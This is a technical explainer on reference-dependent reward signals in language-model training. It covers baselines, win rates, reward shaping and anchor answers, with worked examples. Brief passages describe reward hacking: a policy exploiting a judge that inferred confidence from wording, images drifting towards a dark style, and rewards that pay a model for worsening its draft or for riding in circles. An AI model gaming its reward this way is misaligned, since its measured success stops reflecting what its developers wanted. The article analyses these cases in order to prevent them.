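# Reference-dependent training signals and what they teach a model to value

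## What it means to reward a model for beating a reference

Developers train language models partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the models to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A score can rate an output on its own or compare it with another output. A reference-dependent training signal is a comparative score that rewards the model for doing better than a reference output, such as another model's answer, the model's own earlier draft, or the program that a standard compiler produces.

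Such signals are in common use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection trained its model Beam for conversation by having a second model compare each answer with a fixed "anchor" answer to the same request. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for writing programs for graphics chips that ran faster than a compiler's versions. People also judge results against targets and starting points. Economists and psychologists have spent decades measuring how this affects people's choices, and some of the subject's vocabulary comes from that work.

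### How a reward changes a model

The training method is reinforcement learning, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as a loop. The model writes an output in response to a prompt, and a judge gives the output a number, called the reward. The judge can be a person, another language model, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict people's preferences. An optimiser then slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the loop repeats with new prompts, often for thousands of rounds.

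Researchers call the model in training the policy. The word treats the model as a rule: for each prompt x, the policy π gives every possible output y a probability, π(y | x). A model that receives a request to summarise an article could produce any of a vast number of summaries, some far likelier than others, and training works by shifting those probabilities. At its core the update is

change in parameters ∝ A(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

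The factor on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make output y more likely. The advantage A sets the size and sign of the step. The update makes y more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

The algorithm computes the advantage by subtracting a baseline from the reward. One common baseline is the average reward of the other outputs the policy wrote for the same prompt. Suppose it writes three summaries, and the judge rates them 7, 6 and 5. The first has an advantage of 7 minus the average of 6 and 5, which is +1.5. The second has an advantage of 0, and the third −1.5. Training then pushes the first summary's probability up and the third's down, while the second's advantage of 0 adds no push in either direction.

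Whether a reward is relative depends on what the judge's score measures, not on whether the training algorithm subtracts a baseline. Developers use baselines with all kinds of rewards to make the updates less noisy.

### Four ways to score against a reference

An absolute reward, r(x, y), depends only on the prompt and the output. A relative reward, R(x, y, y_ref), also depends on a reference output. The table compares four common versions, where r is the rating of a new summary and the reference score, r_ref, is 6. The main example is a summary rated 7, and the other two columns show how each version treats a much better summary and a slightly worse one.

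| Form | Formula | Rating 7 | Rating 9 | Rating 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, for comparison | r | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Difference | r − r_ref | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Ratio | r / r_ref | 1.17 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| Win rate | probability that the judge prefers y to y_ref | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Threshold | 1 if r > r_ref, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, used the difference form. Before training, they drew several answers to each prompt from the starting model and scored them with the reward model. During training, they subtracted the average score for each prompt from the reward of every new answer to it.

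Ratios suit quantities such as running time, where the natural measure is the speed-up, or the reference program's time divided by the new program's. Thresholds often include a margin. For example, Dai and colleagues counted a program as faster only if it cut the running time by more than 5%.

The win-rate row needs an assumption, because two ratings don't determine how often a judge would prefer one text to the other. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) sets out the usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)). A one-point lead then wins 73% of the time, provided that one rating point equals one unit on the model's scale. A judge who always picked the higher rating would prefer the 7 every time. Developers can also use the judge's verdicts directly. If each output gets one win-or-lose verdict, its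 reward is 1 or 0, and the win rate is the average reward. Beam's judge used five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which Reflection mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1.

All four forms rank a 7 above a reference of 6, but they differ in how much reward they give for the win. If the scores are instead 4 and 3, the difference is still 1 and the Bradley–Terry win rate is still 0.73, but the ratio rises from 1.17 to 1.33. A ratio therefore gives more reward for the same improvement when the reference is weaker.

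Programs vary widely in how much they can be sped up, and Dai and colleagues found that rewarding the raw speed-up ratio produced outliers and favoured easy cases. They replaced the ratio with a stepped reward: −1 for an incorrect program, 1 for a correct one, 2 for one more than 5% faster than ordinary execution, and 3 for one that also beat the compiler by that margin. On 250 test tasks, the model trained with the stepped reward beat the compiler 96.8% of the time, against 60.4% for the model trained with the ratio. It also had a higher average speed-up (2.11 times against 1.25), even though that measure is the closest to what the ratio rewarded. The stepped reward also added ordinary execution as a second reference, so the use of a threshold may not account for all of the improvement.

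*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison from image generation, which kept the same reward model and changed only the form of the reward. In one version, training maximised the reward model's scores directly. In the other, each image was rewarded for its win rate, the share of other images for the same prompt that it outscored. Maximising the scores directly made the images drift towards a dark style. This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Using win rates substantially reduced the drift.

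### Three meanings of "reference"

Papers on training use "reference" to mean an output the model has to beat, a correct answer, or an earlier version of the model. Only the first makes a reward relative.

One kind of reference is a correct answer, which is used to check the model's output. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the standard formula for mathematics and code, in which an output earns 1 if it is equivalent to the reference answer y* and 0 otherwise. An output can match a correct answer but cannot beat it. The question determines the correct answer, so this kind of reward is absolute. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calls its reward "reference-free", meaning that the judge works without a correct answer. Beam's training included tasks with and without one. For factual questions, a judge checked the model's reply against a verified answer and gave 1 for a correct reply, 0.5 for declining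 to answer and 0 for a wrong reply. Open-ended conversation had no correct answer to check against, so the model was rewarded for beating the anchor answer instead.

The earlier model, usually called the reference policy, appears in a penalty that many training runs add to the reward:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Subtracting it discourages the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

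Developers can leave this penalty out, and Lambert notes that many training runs for reasoning now do. They can also combine it with a relative reward. Shen and colleagues used the same starting model for both, subtracting the scores of its answers as the baseline and using its probabilities to calculate the penalty. An unusual answer that scored far above the baseline would be rewarded for the full difference but still be penalized for being improbable under the starting model.

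Papers do not use the term "reference policy" consistently. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses it to mean the model whose answers the new answers have to beat. A reader has to check whether the reference policy supplies answers to compare with or probabilities to stay close to.

### Reference points in human judgement

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles. Its central claim is that people value gains and losses measured from a reference point, such as what they already have, and not their final wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value function a formula. With the reference point written as z₀ and the outcome as z, it reads:

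v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z ≥ z₀

v(z) = −λ (z₀ − z)^α if z < z₀

The parameter λ represents loss aversion, so when it exceeds 1, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. The exponent α represents diminishing sensitivity, so when it is below 1, each further step from the reference point matters less than the one before, for both gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, from 25 graduate students, were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. If a reader valued summaries this way, with 6 as the reference point, a 7 would be worth 1, an 8 would be worth 1.84 instead of 2, and a 5 would be worth −2.25.

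The curve gives a way to describe training rewards. The difference form is a straight line through the reference, with α and λ both equal to 1. The Bradley–Terry win rate flattens out on both sides, so it has diminishing sensitivity but no loss aversion, because a one-point lead and a one-point deficit move it equally far from 0.5. With a threshold, the whole reward comes from crossing it. Speed-up ratios become more sensitive as the program gets faster. Against a reference program that takes 12 milliseconds, cutting the time to 6 gives a ratio of 2, and cutting another 3 gives a ratio of 4, so the smaller saving brings the larger increase. This may be one source of the outliers in the *CUDA Agent* experiment.

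*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains language models with an objective based on prospect theory's value function. It replaces the function's power curve with a smoother one because the exponent made optimisation unstable. The function models the satisfaction of a person who reads the output, so a model could train on it without becoming averse to losses in its own choices.

Psychologists also study anchoring, in which a person's judgement shifts towards a value they saw beforehand, even an irrelevant one. Anchoring could affect a judge who sees the reference while scoring.

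### From the reward to what the model values

A reference is fixed if nothing the policy does can change it. If the reference is fixed and the judge scores accurately, a better summary never earns less than a worse one in any of the four forms. A relative reward can therefore seem like an indirect way of rewarding good outputs.

That equivalence breaks when the reference is movable, meaning that the policy can influence it. Suppose the model writes both a draft and a final summary, and the reward is the improvement from one to the other. If the draft scores 6 and the final summary scores 7, the reward is 1. The model can raise the reward to 2 either by improving the final summary to 8 or by lowering the draft to 5. An absolute reward on the final summary would increase only with the first change. We should therefore ask when any reference-dependent signal teaches something different from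 "produce good outputs".

The reward formula alone is not enough to settle what it means to reward a model for beating a reference, partly because the measured reward is a stand-in. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which captures what people want, from the proxy reward that training maximises in its place. Beam's developers ran into the gap between the two when they first scored factual answers on a five-step scale that took account of confidence. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the policy learned to exploit this, so the developers switched to a simpler scheme of correct, declined and wrong.

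A model values something, in the sense used here, if its choices favour that thing across many situations, including ones unlike its training. Reward enters training only as a multiplier on parameter changes, and quite different dispositions can earn the same reward on the same prompts, so the reward doesn't settle what the model values. A policy that regularly beats its anchor answers may have learned to write as well as it can, or just well enough to win. If the anchors are strong, these two kinds of policy could earn identical rewards, and someone would have to test them against a very poor opposing answer to see the difference.

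In training, Beam picked up a minor habit that spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it. In some tasks, a simulated customer left out necessary information, so the model had to ask follow-up questions to succeed. After training on these tasks, it also asked needless questions in other conversations, which the developers reduced by adding penalties. Such a habit probably doesn't amount to a value, but the rewards on the customer tasks did not reveal it, because asking questions was the right thing to do there. Reflection guarded against such surprises mainly by collecting new human ratings every two weeks on answers from the latest versions of the model.

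## How to tell whether a reference changes what is learned

Subtracting a fixed reference score from every reward changes neither the average direction in which training moves a policy nor which policy is best. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first claim for REINFORCE, the family of algorithms behind the update rule above. The second can be proved in one line. Both results depend on a few assumptions, and a reference starts to affect what is learned when a training signal breaks one of them.

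### Why a fixed reference drops out

Let b(x) be the reference score for prompt x. If the reward is the difference r(x, y) − b(x), the average update on that prompt is a sum over all possible outputs y:

Σ π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − b(x)] × ∇ log π(y | x)

A probability times the gradient of its logarithm equals the gradient of the probability itself, so the reference contributes

−b(x) × Σ ∇π(y | x) = −b(x) × ∇ Σ π(y | x) = −b(x) × ∇1 = 0

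Subtracting a fixed reference b(x) that depends only on the prompt x does not change the expected policy-gradient update. The subtraction contributes only b(x) times the gradient of the total probability of all possible outputs, which is zero because that total is always 1. The best policy also stays the same, because every policy's average reward on the prompt falls by b(x), which preserves their order and the gaps between them. This also holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty does not depend on b(x).

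Suppose a policy can write only two summaries, which the judge rates 7 and 5. It chooses the better one with probability p, and a single parameter θ controls p through p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The gradient of the log probability is then 1 − p for the better summary and −p for the worse one. The average update to θ is

without a reference: p × 7 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 5 × (−p) = 2p(1 − p)

with a reference of 6: p × 1 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−1) × (−p) = 2p(1 − p)

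The average reward is 5 + 2p without the reference and 2p − 1 with it, and both are highest at p = 1. Single updates differ much more. At p = 0.5 without the reference, θ moves by +3.5 if the policy writes the better summary and by −2.5 if it writes the worse one. With the reference, θ moves by +0.5 either way. The average update is +0.5 in both cases, but the reference removes the noise.

Williams requires the baseline to be independent of the sampled output, given the prompt and the current parameters. The baseline can therefore differ between prompts, follow a running average of past rewards, or be computed from other outputs sampled from the policy for the same prompt. Those other outputs change as the policy changes, but the output used for the update does not affect them.

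Some algorithms cancel a fixed reference exactly, not just on average. When the baseline is the average reward of the other outputs, as in the earlier example of three summaries, subtracting 6 from every rating also lowers the baseline by 6, so the advantages stay the same. The reference that Shen and colleagues subtracted for each prompt was also fixed, because they drew the reference answers before training. Subtracting it could make training steadier, but it could not change which policy scores best on the reward model.

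### Four ways to break the result

The result can fail even when each reward looks like a simple comparison.

- The reward passes the difference through a curve. One approach to a task always scores 7, and another scores 10 or 5 with equal odds. Subtracting 6 favours the second approach (1.5 against 1 on average), while a threshold at 6 favours the first (1 against 0.5), and a threshold at 8 favours the second again.
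- The reward rescales the difference by a different amount for each prompt. A change in style raises the score on one prompt by 2 and lowers it on another by 1, for a net gain. Dividing by reference scores of 10 and 2 turns this into +0.2 and −0.5, a net loss.
- The policy can move the reference, as with the earlier draft and final summary. Even a worse final version can then earn more: going from 2 to 6 earns 4, and going from 6 to 7 earns 1.
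- The policy can choose its task, and the reference comes with the task. Revising a good essay takes it from 8 to 9, and revising a poor one takes it from 2 to 5. An absolute reward favours picking the good essay, and the difference favours the poor one.

The first two cases are consistent with the earlier point that a better summary never earns less than a worse one under any of the four forms, because that point only compares single outputs for the same prompt. The sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order, because a policy often has to commit to an approach whose outcome is uncertain, and one set of parameters has to serve every prompt. Caps on rewards are a common kind of curve, and the popular training algorithm GRPO rescales by the spread of scores on each prompt.

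In the other two cases, b depends on what the policy does, so it can't come outside the sum in the proof. If a developer wants an editing model to work where it can add the most, the reference belongs in the goal. It's a problem when someone adds a reference to reduce noise and doesn't notice that it also changes the task.

### Rewards for improving step by step

An agent that revises its work in stages can earn a reward for each improvement. The reference at each step is then the previous version of the work, which the agent can influence. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies a condition under which this kind of reward is still harmless.

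They considered agents that move between states, such as versions of a document or positions on a map. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds an extra reward to each move from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the rewards never changes which policies are best. They also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make a worse policy rank first in some task.

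Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) go through the proof. The extra reward lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. The potential corresponds to b(x), with the current state in place of the prompt. The same shift applies to every policy, so near-best policies stay near-best. Potentials can also speed up learning. If Φ(s) equals the best total reward the agent could still earn from s, every state's remaining value becomes 0, and the agent can identify a good move from the immediate reward alone.

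Improvement rewards fit this pattern. Suppose the original reward is the final version's score, given once when the agent submits it. The potential is the current score, which falls to 0 on submission, and γ is 1. The reward for each revision is then the change in score, and the reward for submitting is the final score minus itself, which is 0. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total is the final score minus the initial score. Since the initial score is fixed, the agent does best by making the final version as good as it can. A document that goes from 5 to 2 to 7 gets a total reward of −3 + 5 = 2, the same as one that goes straight from 5 to 7.

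Now suppose that only gains count, and a step that makes the document worse earns 0 instead of a negative reward. The path 5, 2, 7 then earns 5, while the path 5, 7 still earns 2. In general,

total of the gains = final score − initial score + total of the drops

so the agent earns an extra point for every point it loses along the way. Going through 5, 2, 7, 2, 7 earns 10. A designer might ignore losses for a kind reason, such as not wanting to discourage experiments, and end up paying the learner to go backwards first.

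This happened in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen quotes them as writing that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

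Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with a row of states in which every step gives a reward of −1, each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat them forever. If stepping back also subtracts 3, the pair earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as two steps without any bonus.

Leaving out γ can also cause trouble. If the agent discounts later rewards but the designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the reward, that reward equals F plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). The second term rewards the agent for being in a high-scoring state. With γ = 0.9 and a score of 7, it adds 0.7 per step, so an agent may gain by delaying the end of the task.

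### Several agents with one shared score

References can also help a group of agents learn from a common result. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* studies large groups where each agent learns from its own reward, but the designer cares only about one score, G, for the whole group. Giving every agent G as its reward gives them all the right goal, but in a large group each agent can hardly distinguish its own effect on G from everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer compare this with stock options, which tend to motivate people better in small companies than in large ones.

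Their remedy is a difference reward. If z stands for the actions of all the agents and z₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except agent i, then agent i earns

G(z) − D(z₋ᵢ)

The subtracted term must not depend on agent i's action. Then any change of action that raises the agent's reward raises G by the same amount. If the term did depend on that action, the agent could raise its reward just by making the subtracted term smaller.

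The simplest D is the score the group would have had if agent i had taken some standard action, such as doing nothing. Wolpert and Tumer found that, under mild approximations, the signal is clearer when D is the average of G over all the actions agent i might have taken, weighted by the probability of each. But an agent that learns from this reward changes its own probabilities, so the reference goes out of date. Wolpert and Tumer therefore usually preferred a standard action, which they set close to the agent's average behaviour.

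Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, tested these rewards with 60 simulated agents that chose which nights of the week to visit a bar, which is dull with too few visitors and unpleasant with too many. In the version with one visit a week, a night with y visitors adds y × e^(−y/3) to the group's score, which peaks at three visitors. A fourth visitor lowers that night's contribution from about 1.10 to 1.05. If the standard action is staying at home, the fourth visitor's reward is this change of −0.05, whatever happens on the other six nights.

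Agents that all received G did poorly in every version of the problem. Agents did well in every version when the standard action was an average of the available choices. When the standard action was attending every night, they did badly in the versions with only a few visits a week. None of these references changed which group behaviour was best, so the differences came entirely from how well the agents could learn that behaviour.

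### When the average update is not enough

The invariance proof applies to the average over all outputs the current policy could produce. A real training run uses a limited number of outputs, and an older copy of the policy may have produced them.

Without a reference, the earlier summaries' ratings of 7 and 5 are both positive, so each update makes whichever summary the policy just wrote more likely. If the policy happens to write the lower-rated summary many times in a row, it may end up writing it nearly every time and have little chance to learn that the other is better. Williams pointed out this danger in 1992 and noted that any baseline between the two scores removes it in this case, because every update then makes the better output more likely.

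Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, measured the effect in bandit problems, where a policy repeatedly picks one of a few options. With two options worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the worse option, depending on the size of the updates. Noise alone could not explain such failures. On a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, they compared two baselines that make the updates equally noisy, one above the least noisy baseline and one the same distance below it. All 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best option, while some with the lower baseline got stuck on the second best. They also proved that the least noisy baseline can lead to a worse option where a noisier one would not.

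Those failure proofs apply to the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes very large steps after unlikely choices. Chung and colleagues proved a convergence result for the ordinary gradient on the two-option problem, although their experiments showed similar tendencies. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) attributes the benefit of using the average reward as a baseline to less aggressive updates, again for the natural gradient. It is still unknown how often a language model gets stuck in this way because of a poor baseline.

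Older data cause a different problem. Suppose an earlier copy of the policy wrote the two summaries and chose the better one with probability q. A baseline b then adds b(p − q) to the average update, which is 0 only if the current policy matches the old one. Raising the baseline pushes the policy away from the old copy, and lowering it pulls the policy back toward it.

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025) derives a formula for the policy that training converges to without correcting for the age of the data. The table applies it to a case with three answers, where the old copy's average score is 6.3.

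| | Answer scoring 9 | Answer scoring 7 | Answer scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old copy | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| After training, baseline 4 | 11% | 72% | 17% |
| After training, baseline 5 | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| After training, baseline 6.3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Raising the baseline helps until it reaches the old copy's average. At that point, the policy abruptly puts all its probability on the answer with the largest product of old probability and advantage. Here that answer is the 7, because the old copy produced it often, and the policy permanently stops producing the 9.

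Arnal and colleagues saw a similar abrupt change in a language model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on high-school mathematics problems, using answers from a copy of the model that they updated every 250 steps. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. All seven runs that set the baseline to the average reward collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training much more stable.

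A later comparison is less clear-cut. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), the lowered baseline averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO, but it did worse on three of them. The two methods also differ in more than their baselines. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) casts more doubt on whether a baseline can fix the problem. It argues that the baseline generally has to drop to the lowest reward to guarantee stability, and that the model then learns nothing from its failures.

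Whether it is safer to set the baseline too high or too low therefore depends on where the data come from. With fresh samples, a low baseline is risky because it reinforces whatever the policy happens to do, so later samples contain more of it. With old data, which don't change with the policy, a high baseline is the greater risk because it keeps pushing the policy away from old failures that it may no longer produce.

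Weighting each old output by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one restores the original proof, but over long texts these weights usually become extremely noisy. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, showed that, for a broad class of updates, the only other way to keep the best policy stable is a KL penalty with exactly the right baseline. If the reference policy chooses between the summaries with rewards 7 and 5 with equal probability, and the penalty strength β is 2, the best policy picks the 7 about 73% of the time, and the reward minus the penalty is 6.24 for both summaries. A baseline of 6.24 makes every advantage 0, so it no longer matters which policy generated the data. With a baseline of 6, each summary keeps an advantage of 0.24, which pulls the policy towards whatever the old policy produced most. Cao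 and colleagues showed that deliberately lowering the baseline can be a form of caution, since it keeps the policy near outputs for which there is evidence.

### A short checklist

1. Is the reward a plain difference? Curves and per-prompt rescaling can change which policy is best.
2. Can the policy affect the reference score through anything that the reward gives it credit for, including earlier drafts?
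3. Does the policy choose its own tasks? If so, the reference also rewards choosing tasks with weak references.
4. If the reward pays for progress, does a loss cost as much as the same gain pays, with the right discount?
5. If several agents share a score, does the subtracted term stay the same when only this agent acts differently?
6. Did the current policy write the training data? If not, how does the baseline compare with the average reward in those data, and does anything correct for their age?

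## Choosing the outputs to compare against

The choice of reference can change which policy is best when the reward is a win rate or a threshold, but not when the reward is the plain difference from a fixed score.

Developers usually take reference outputs from one of three places. They can store answers from the starting model before training begins. This takes little compute because they generate and score each answer only once, and the reference reflects how hard each prompt is for the model. They can also collect strong answers from people or a better model, which costs more but leaves the policy room to improve against them throughout training. Or they can use the policy's other answers to the same prompt, which the training algorithm often generates anyway. Those answers are always about as good as the one they are compared with, but they improve along with the policy, so its average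 win rate against them stays at 50%.

The strength of the reference matters because comparisons provide little information when one side almost always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy whose summaries score the same as the reference wins 50% of comparisons, and raising its score by one point increases that to 73%. If the policy is four points ahead, the same improvement raises its win rate only from 98.2% to 99.3%. If it is four points behind, its win rate goes from 1.8% to 4.7%.

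Giving each comparison a single win-or-lose verdict makes this worse. Suppose the policy writes eight summaries, the judge compares each with the reference, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. A policy that wins 95% of its comparisons will win all eight 66% of the time. Every advantage is then 0, and the prompt adds nothing to the update. A policy that loses 95% of the time has the same problem, although training can ease it as the policy catches up. With a weak reference, the problem grows as the policy improves, so developers may have to replace the reference during a long run.

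When people label pairs of answers in advance, a related question is which pairs to label. Han and colleagues proposed generating a large pool of answers from the starting model and labeling only the most informative pairs. In tests on film reviews and assistant conversations, this method made better use of a given number of labels than common ways of choosing pairs.

### Stored answers from the starting model

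Shen and colleagues' method, contrastive rewards, subtracts the average score of stored answers from the reward. They tested it on Llama 7B with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards and uses the predictions as a baseline. The table compares the resulting model with one trained by ordinary PPO.

| Task | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 32.4% | 52.9% | 14.7% |
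| Helpfulness | 58.0% | 7.0% | 35.0% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 59.0% | 13.0% | 31.0% |
| Safety | 36.7% | 32.7% | 30.6% |

These are described as human evaluations, but people judged only the cases where GPT-4 rated the answers a tie or changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. The margins are also rough. The summarisation row adds to 103%, and another table in the paper gives the helpfulness result as 48.0% to 29.5%. GPT-4's own verdicts favoured the contrastive model on all four tasks, by 7 to 27 percentage points.

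Shen and colleagues explained the gains with a theorem about rewards that are either 0 or 1. Let c₀ be the chance that the reward model scores a bad answer as good, c₁ the chance that it scores a good answer as bad, and q the chance that the new answer really is good. The theorem gives

average of (r − r_ref) = (1 − c₀ − c₁) × P(r ≠ r_ref) × (2q − 1)

They concluded that contrastive rewards reduce the influence of prompts where the reward model is unreliable, encourage answers that differ from the stored ones, and put less weight on hard prompts.

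The theorem assumes that the two measured rewards are independent once the new answer's true quality is known, but the proof also requires the chance that the two rewards agree to be the same for good and bad new answers. Suppose the reward model is perfect, and the policy and the starting model each write good answers 80% of the time, independently. The theorem's assumption holds, but the formula gives 1 × 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.19, while the actual average difference is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The second condition fails here because it would require the starting model to write good answers exactly half the time.

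Even a correct formula for the average reward would not show that the subtraction helps. Because the stored answers are fixed, the subtraction shifts the reward of every answer to a given prompt by the same amount, so a bad answer that the reward model overrates stays just as overrated relative to the others. Of the claimed benefits, only reduced noise follows from the subtraction, and PPO's own baseline already provides some of that. One experiment is also hard to reconcile with the theorem, because the gains were largest on prompts where the starting model had scored poorly, and those prompts should have received less weight.

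Some of the improvement may come from another part of the method, the rescaling of rewards. Subtracting the stored scores made the rewards small, so Shen and colleagues multiplied them by the average original reward divided by the average contrastive reward. If new answers average 7 and stored ones average 6, the contrastive reward averages 1 and the factor is 7. A one-point gap between two new answers then counts as seven points against the KL penalty, as if the penalty were one-seventh as strong. The results therefore support the method as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the reference.

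The number of stored answers did seem to matter. On helpfulness, the margin over PPO rose from 2.9 percentage points with one stored answer per prompt to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. A single answer may be unusually good or bad, so the average of several gives a better estimate of how hard the prompt is.

### Counting wins against several answers

Some judges are better at comparing answers than at rating them. One example is a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment of two answers and then picks the better one. Developers have often used the probability it assigns to its verdict as the reward. But after a page of reasoning, that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, even when the two answers are almost equally good.

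*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts wins instead of using the probabilities. An answer earns 0.1 for each comparison it wins. One version compares it with the other answers in its group, and the other compares it with anchors, which are stored answers from a fixed model. An answer that beats six of eight anchors earns 0.6. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, trained to reason before answering, with a judge of the same size.

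| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against fixed anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |

The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard figures are win rates against answers from a version of GPT-4. Judging each pair eight times and taking the majority verdict raised the anchor version's win rate on AlpacaEval to 41.3%. Counting wins clearly helped, but some of the gain may come from making more comparisons, because the probability-based reward used only one reference, the policy's own most likely answer.

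The advantage of fixed anchors over groupmates is less clear. With a smaller judge, the groupmate version did slightly better on AlpacaEval (36.4% against 35.8%). Wang and colleagues argue that when anchors come from the current policy, an answer's reward can fall as the anchors improve, even though the answer is no worse. But their training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, so a similar fall for every answer in the group would change little. This may be why the two versions scored so similarly.

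Using anchors can also reduce the number of comparisons, depending on how many answers and anchors there are. Comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing every pair among the eight answers takes only 28. With 32 answers, using eight anchors takes 256 comparisons instead of 496. Eight or 16 anchors were enough for most of the gain. Performance levelled off or fell slightly with 256 anchors, perhaps because many of them were near-duplicates.

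### The mix of references can decide the winner

Suppose a judge compares two summaries, A and B, with two references, R1 and R2. A beats R1 90% of the time and R2 40% of the time. B beats each of them 60% of the time. The better summary then depends on how often each reference appears:

| Mix of references | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% R1, 50% R2 | 65% | 60% |
| 20% R1, 80% R2 | 50% | 60% |

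A has the higher win rate whenever R1 makes up more than 40% of the comparisons. Changing R1's share can therefore change which summary ranks higher, even if the summaries stay the same and the judge makes no mistakes. For example, A might be thorough but long, so most readers prefer A to a careless summary, but many prefer a concise summary to A.

This reversal cannot happen if a single score determines every preference. Suppose each output y has a score s(y), and its chance of beating a reference R always rises with s(y) − s(R), as in the Bradley–Terry model. If A's score is higher than B's, A has the better chance against every reference, and therefore against every mix of them. No single score can produce the results in the example, because those against R1 require s(A) > s(B) and those against R2 require s(B) > s(A).

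The guarantee applies to individual outputs, not to policies that gamble on an uncertain approach, as in the earlier example of a threshold at 6 or 8.

Win rates against a mix of opponents are closely related to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often voters place them above other candidates. Adding near-copies of one candidate can change how the Borda count ranks the others, just as adding more copies of R2 puts B ahead of A. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard preference learning implicitly uses this rule when raters differ in ways the data don't record. A reward model trained on comparisons can therefore depend on the mix of outputs in its training data, even if it later rates each output on its own.

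Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, built the mix of reference answers into the training objective. Their policy maximises a function of the probability that its answers are preferred to those drawn from a specified distribution, without assuming that a single score explains the preferences. Someone still has to choose that distribution, but the choice is explicit. If the reference answers come from the policy itself, the mix changes during training, and the policy could favour A early on and B later. Reporting the win rate against each reference separately would reveal such a reversal, which an overall average would hide.

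### The group average as a reference

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the policy's other answers in a different way. It scores each answer in a group, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Summaries rated 7, 6 and 5 have a mean rating of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Summaries rated 9, 6 and 3 get the same advantages.

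Adding the same number to every score in a group, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, therefore doesn't change the advantages. So when GRPO uses a stored reference and every answer to a prompt has the same reference score, the difference r − r_ref and the ratio r / r_ref (for positive r_ref) produce the same advantages as r alone. The reference can affect the advantages only if the reward is something like a win rate or a threshold, or if GRPO combines the reward with others.

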